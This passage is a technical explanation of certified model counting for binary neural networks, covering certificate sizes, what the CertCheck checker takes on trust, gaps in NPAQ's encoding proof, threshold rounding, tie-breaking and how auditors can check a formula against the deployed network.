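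BNNs were much harder for these tools at first. Yang and colleagues tested two certified counters on the 960 robustness formulas from NPAQ, with the same limits. One worked on formulas in clause form, and the other handled the neurons directly:

| | Clause form | Neurons handled directly |
|---|---|---|
| Counter finished and wrote a certificate | 663 | 832 |
| Checker verified the certificate | 41 | 827 |
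| Share of all 960 formulas verified | 4% | 86% |

The clause form fails mainly because of the helper variables. A certificate must record the value of every variable for each violation it lists. In the run with 2^50 violations, the nine rounds list about 1,200 assignments. With 3.5 million variables, as in NPAQ's largest formulas, the certificate would hold more than four billion values. If the formula contains only the input bits and the neurons, the certificate for a network with 400 hidden neurons holds about 600,000 values.

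Here too, the direct counter finished fewer formulas when it had to write certificates, down from 868 without them. Of the 125 formulas without any violation, Yang and colleagues certified 124 within 500 seconds. These certificates provide evidence for a count of zero, which would otherwise have none.

### What the checker takes on trust

A verified certificate still depends on the random bits and on software that the proof does not cover. CertCheck's core was generated from the Isabelle proof, but the code that reads files, parses formulas and calls the UNSAT checker was written by hand. If the parser misread a clause, CertCheck would certify a count for a different formula. The user also has to trust Isabelle, the compiler and the computer.

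The formula is a larger concern because CertCheck has no access to the network. The toy network f2, whose violations are 001 and 011, shows what can go wrong. Every number below is the exact count for the formula and the list of input variables that the counter receives:

| Mistake | Certified count |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| The list of input variables leaves out x2 | 1 |
| The threshold of v1 is 1 instead of 2 | 1 |
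| The threshold of v1 is 3 instead of 2 | 4 |
| The formula allows y = 0 even when all hidden neurons are 1 | 4 |

In the second row, the two violations differ only in x2, so without x2 the counter cannot tell them apart.

### The proof for NPAQ's encoding

Baluta and colleagues proved on paper that their clauses preserve the count. They require two things of an encoding:

- Every input with the stated behaviour extends to at least one assignment that satisfies the clauses.
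- Every assignment that satisfies the clauses has an input with the stated behaviour.

If the first condition fails, the formula omits some violations and the count is too low. If the second fails, the formula includes inputs that are not violations and the count is too high.

They also prove that these conditions still hold when the tool joins the clauses for many neurons, as long as the encodings of different neurons do not share helper variables. If a programming error gave two neurons the same helper variable, one neuron's clauses might require it to be 1 and the other's 0, and the formula would lose valid inputs. The pen-and-paper proof covers the method, but nobody has published a machine-checked proof for NPAQ's 4,600 lines of code.

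The written proof also omits a step. Its lemma about sorting circuits covers the case where a threshold condition must hold, such as "at least two of these bits are 1". The encoding of a hidden neuron must also ensure that fewer than two of the bits are 1 when the neuron's output is 0. Otherwise, the formula would allow several outputs for the same input, as in the last row of the table. NPAQ's results suggest that the tool handles this correctly. If the formulas generally allowed several labels per input, the trojan counts could not be as low as 0.15%, and the fairness percentages for each network and attribute would add up to far more than 100%.

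Formulas with direct neuron constraints avoid this step because they need no sorting circuits or helper variables. They still require translating trained weights into whole-number thresholds. Yang and colleagues start their definitions from whole-number biases, so their proof does not cover this translation either.

### From trained weights to thresholds

Rounding a threshold up to a whole number, such as 1.065 to 2 for v1, changes nothing in exact arithmetic, but computers store the batch normalization constants with limited precision. Suppose a neuron has 100 input bits and an exact threshold of 50, but the translation program computes 50.000001 and rounds up to 51. The formula and the network then give different outputs for that neuron on every input with exactly 50 ones, about 8% of all inputs. The network on the device also computes with limited precision, so it could deviate from the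 exact threshold too. Such cases should be rare, but a program can look for them by flagging every threshold very close to a whole number.

The translation must also handle negative scaling constants separately. Dividing by a negative constant reverses the inequality, so the neuron outputs 1 when the sum is small instead of large. The constant for v1 is 0.8, so its inequality keeps its direction.

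The network chooses the label with the highest score, and two labels can tie. *BDD4BNN* specifies that the first of the tied labels wins. Baluta and colleagues give no rule for ties in their definition of the output layer. If an encoding breaks ties differently from the real network, it assigns some inputs the wrong label. The two tools could also have counted different sets of images for this reason.

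*BDD4BNN* is only a partial check on NPAQ's translation. It replaces the clauses, the solver and the random constraints with decision diagrams, but it derives the threshold conditions in a similar way to NPAQ, so a mistake in that step could affect both tools.

### The inputs and the deployed network

The user also has to describe the inputs correctly. In the fairness experiments, the race attribute has five categories encoded in three bits, which leaves three of the eight possible settings unused. Baluta and colleagues added conditions to exclude these. Without those conditions, the formula would have allowed records that cannot exist, and the checker would have certified the resulting count.

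The formula also has to describe the network in use. The two may differ if a developer retrains the network after the count or the device processes images differently. Baluta and colleagues made NPAQ's test images by shrinking and simplifying 28×28-pixel greyscale images, and the count covers only what happens after that preparation.

An auditor can test this match by running the deployed network on the violations listed in the certificate. Each round lists every violation in a randomly selected cell, so nine rounds typically give about 550 violations spread over the whole set. If 1% of the formula's solutions were not real violations, the lists would very probably include at least one of them. The network would handle that input correctly, and the auditor would know that the formula doesn't match the network.

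Violations that the formula leaves out are harder to detect, because they never appear in a certificate. An auditor who knows some violations, for example from an attack on the network, can fix the input bits to each one and use the solver to check whether the formula accepts it. If violations are rare, the region is too large to check exhaustively, and no attack has found any, the auditor may have none to test.
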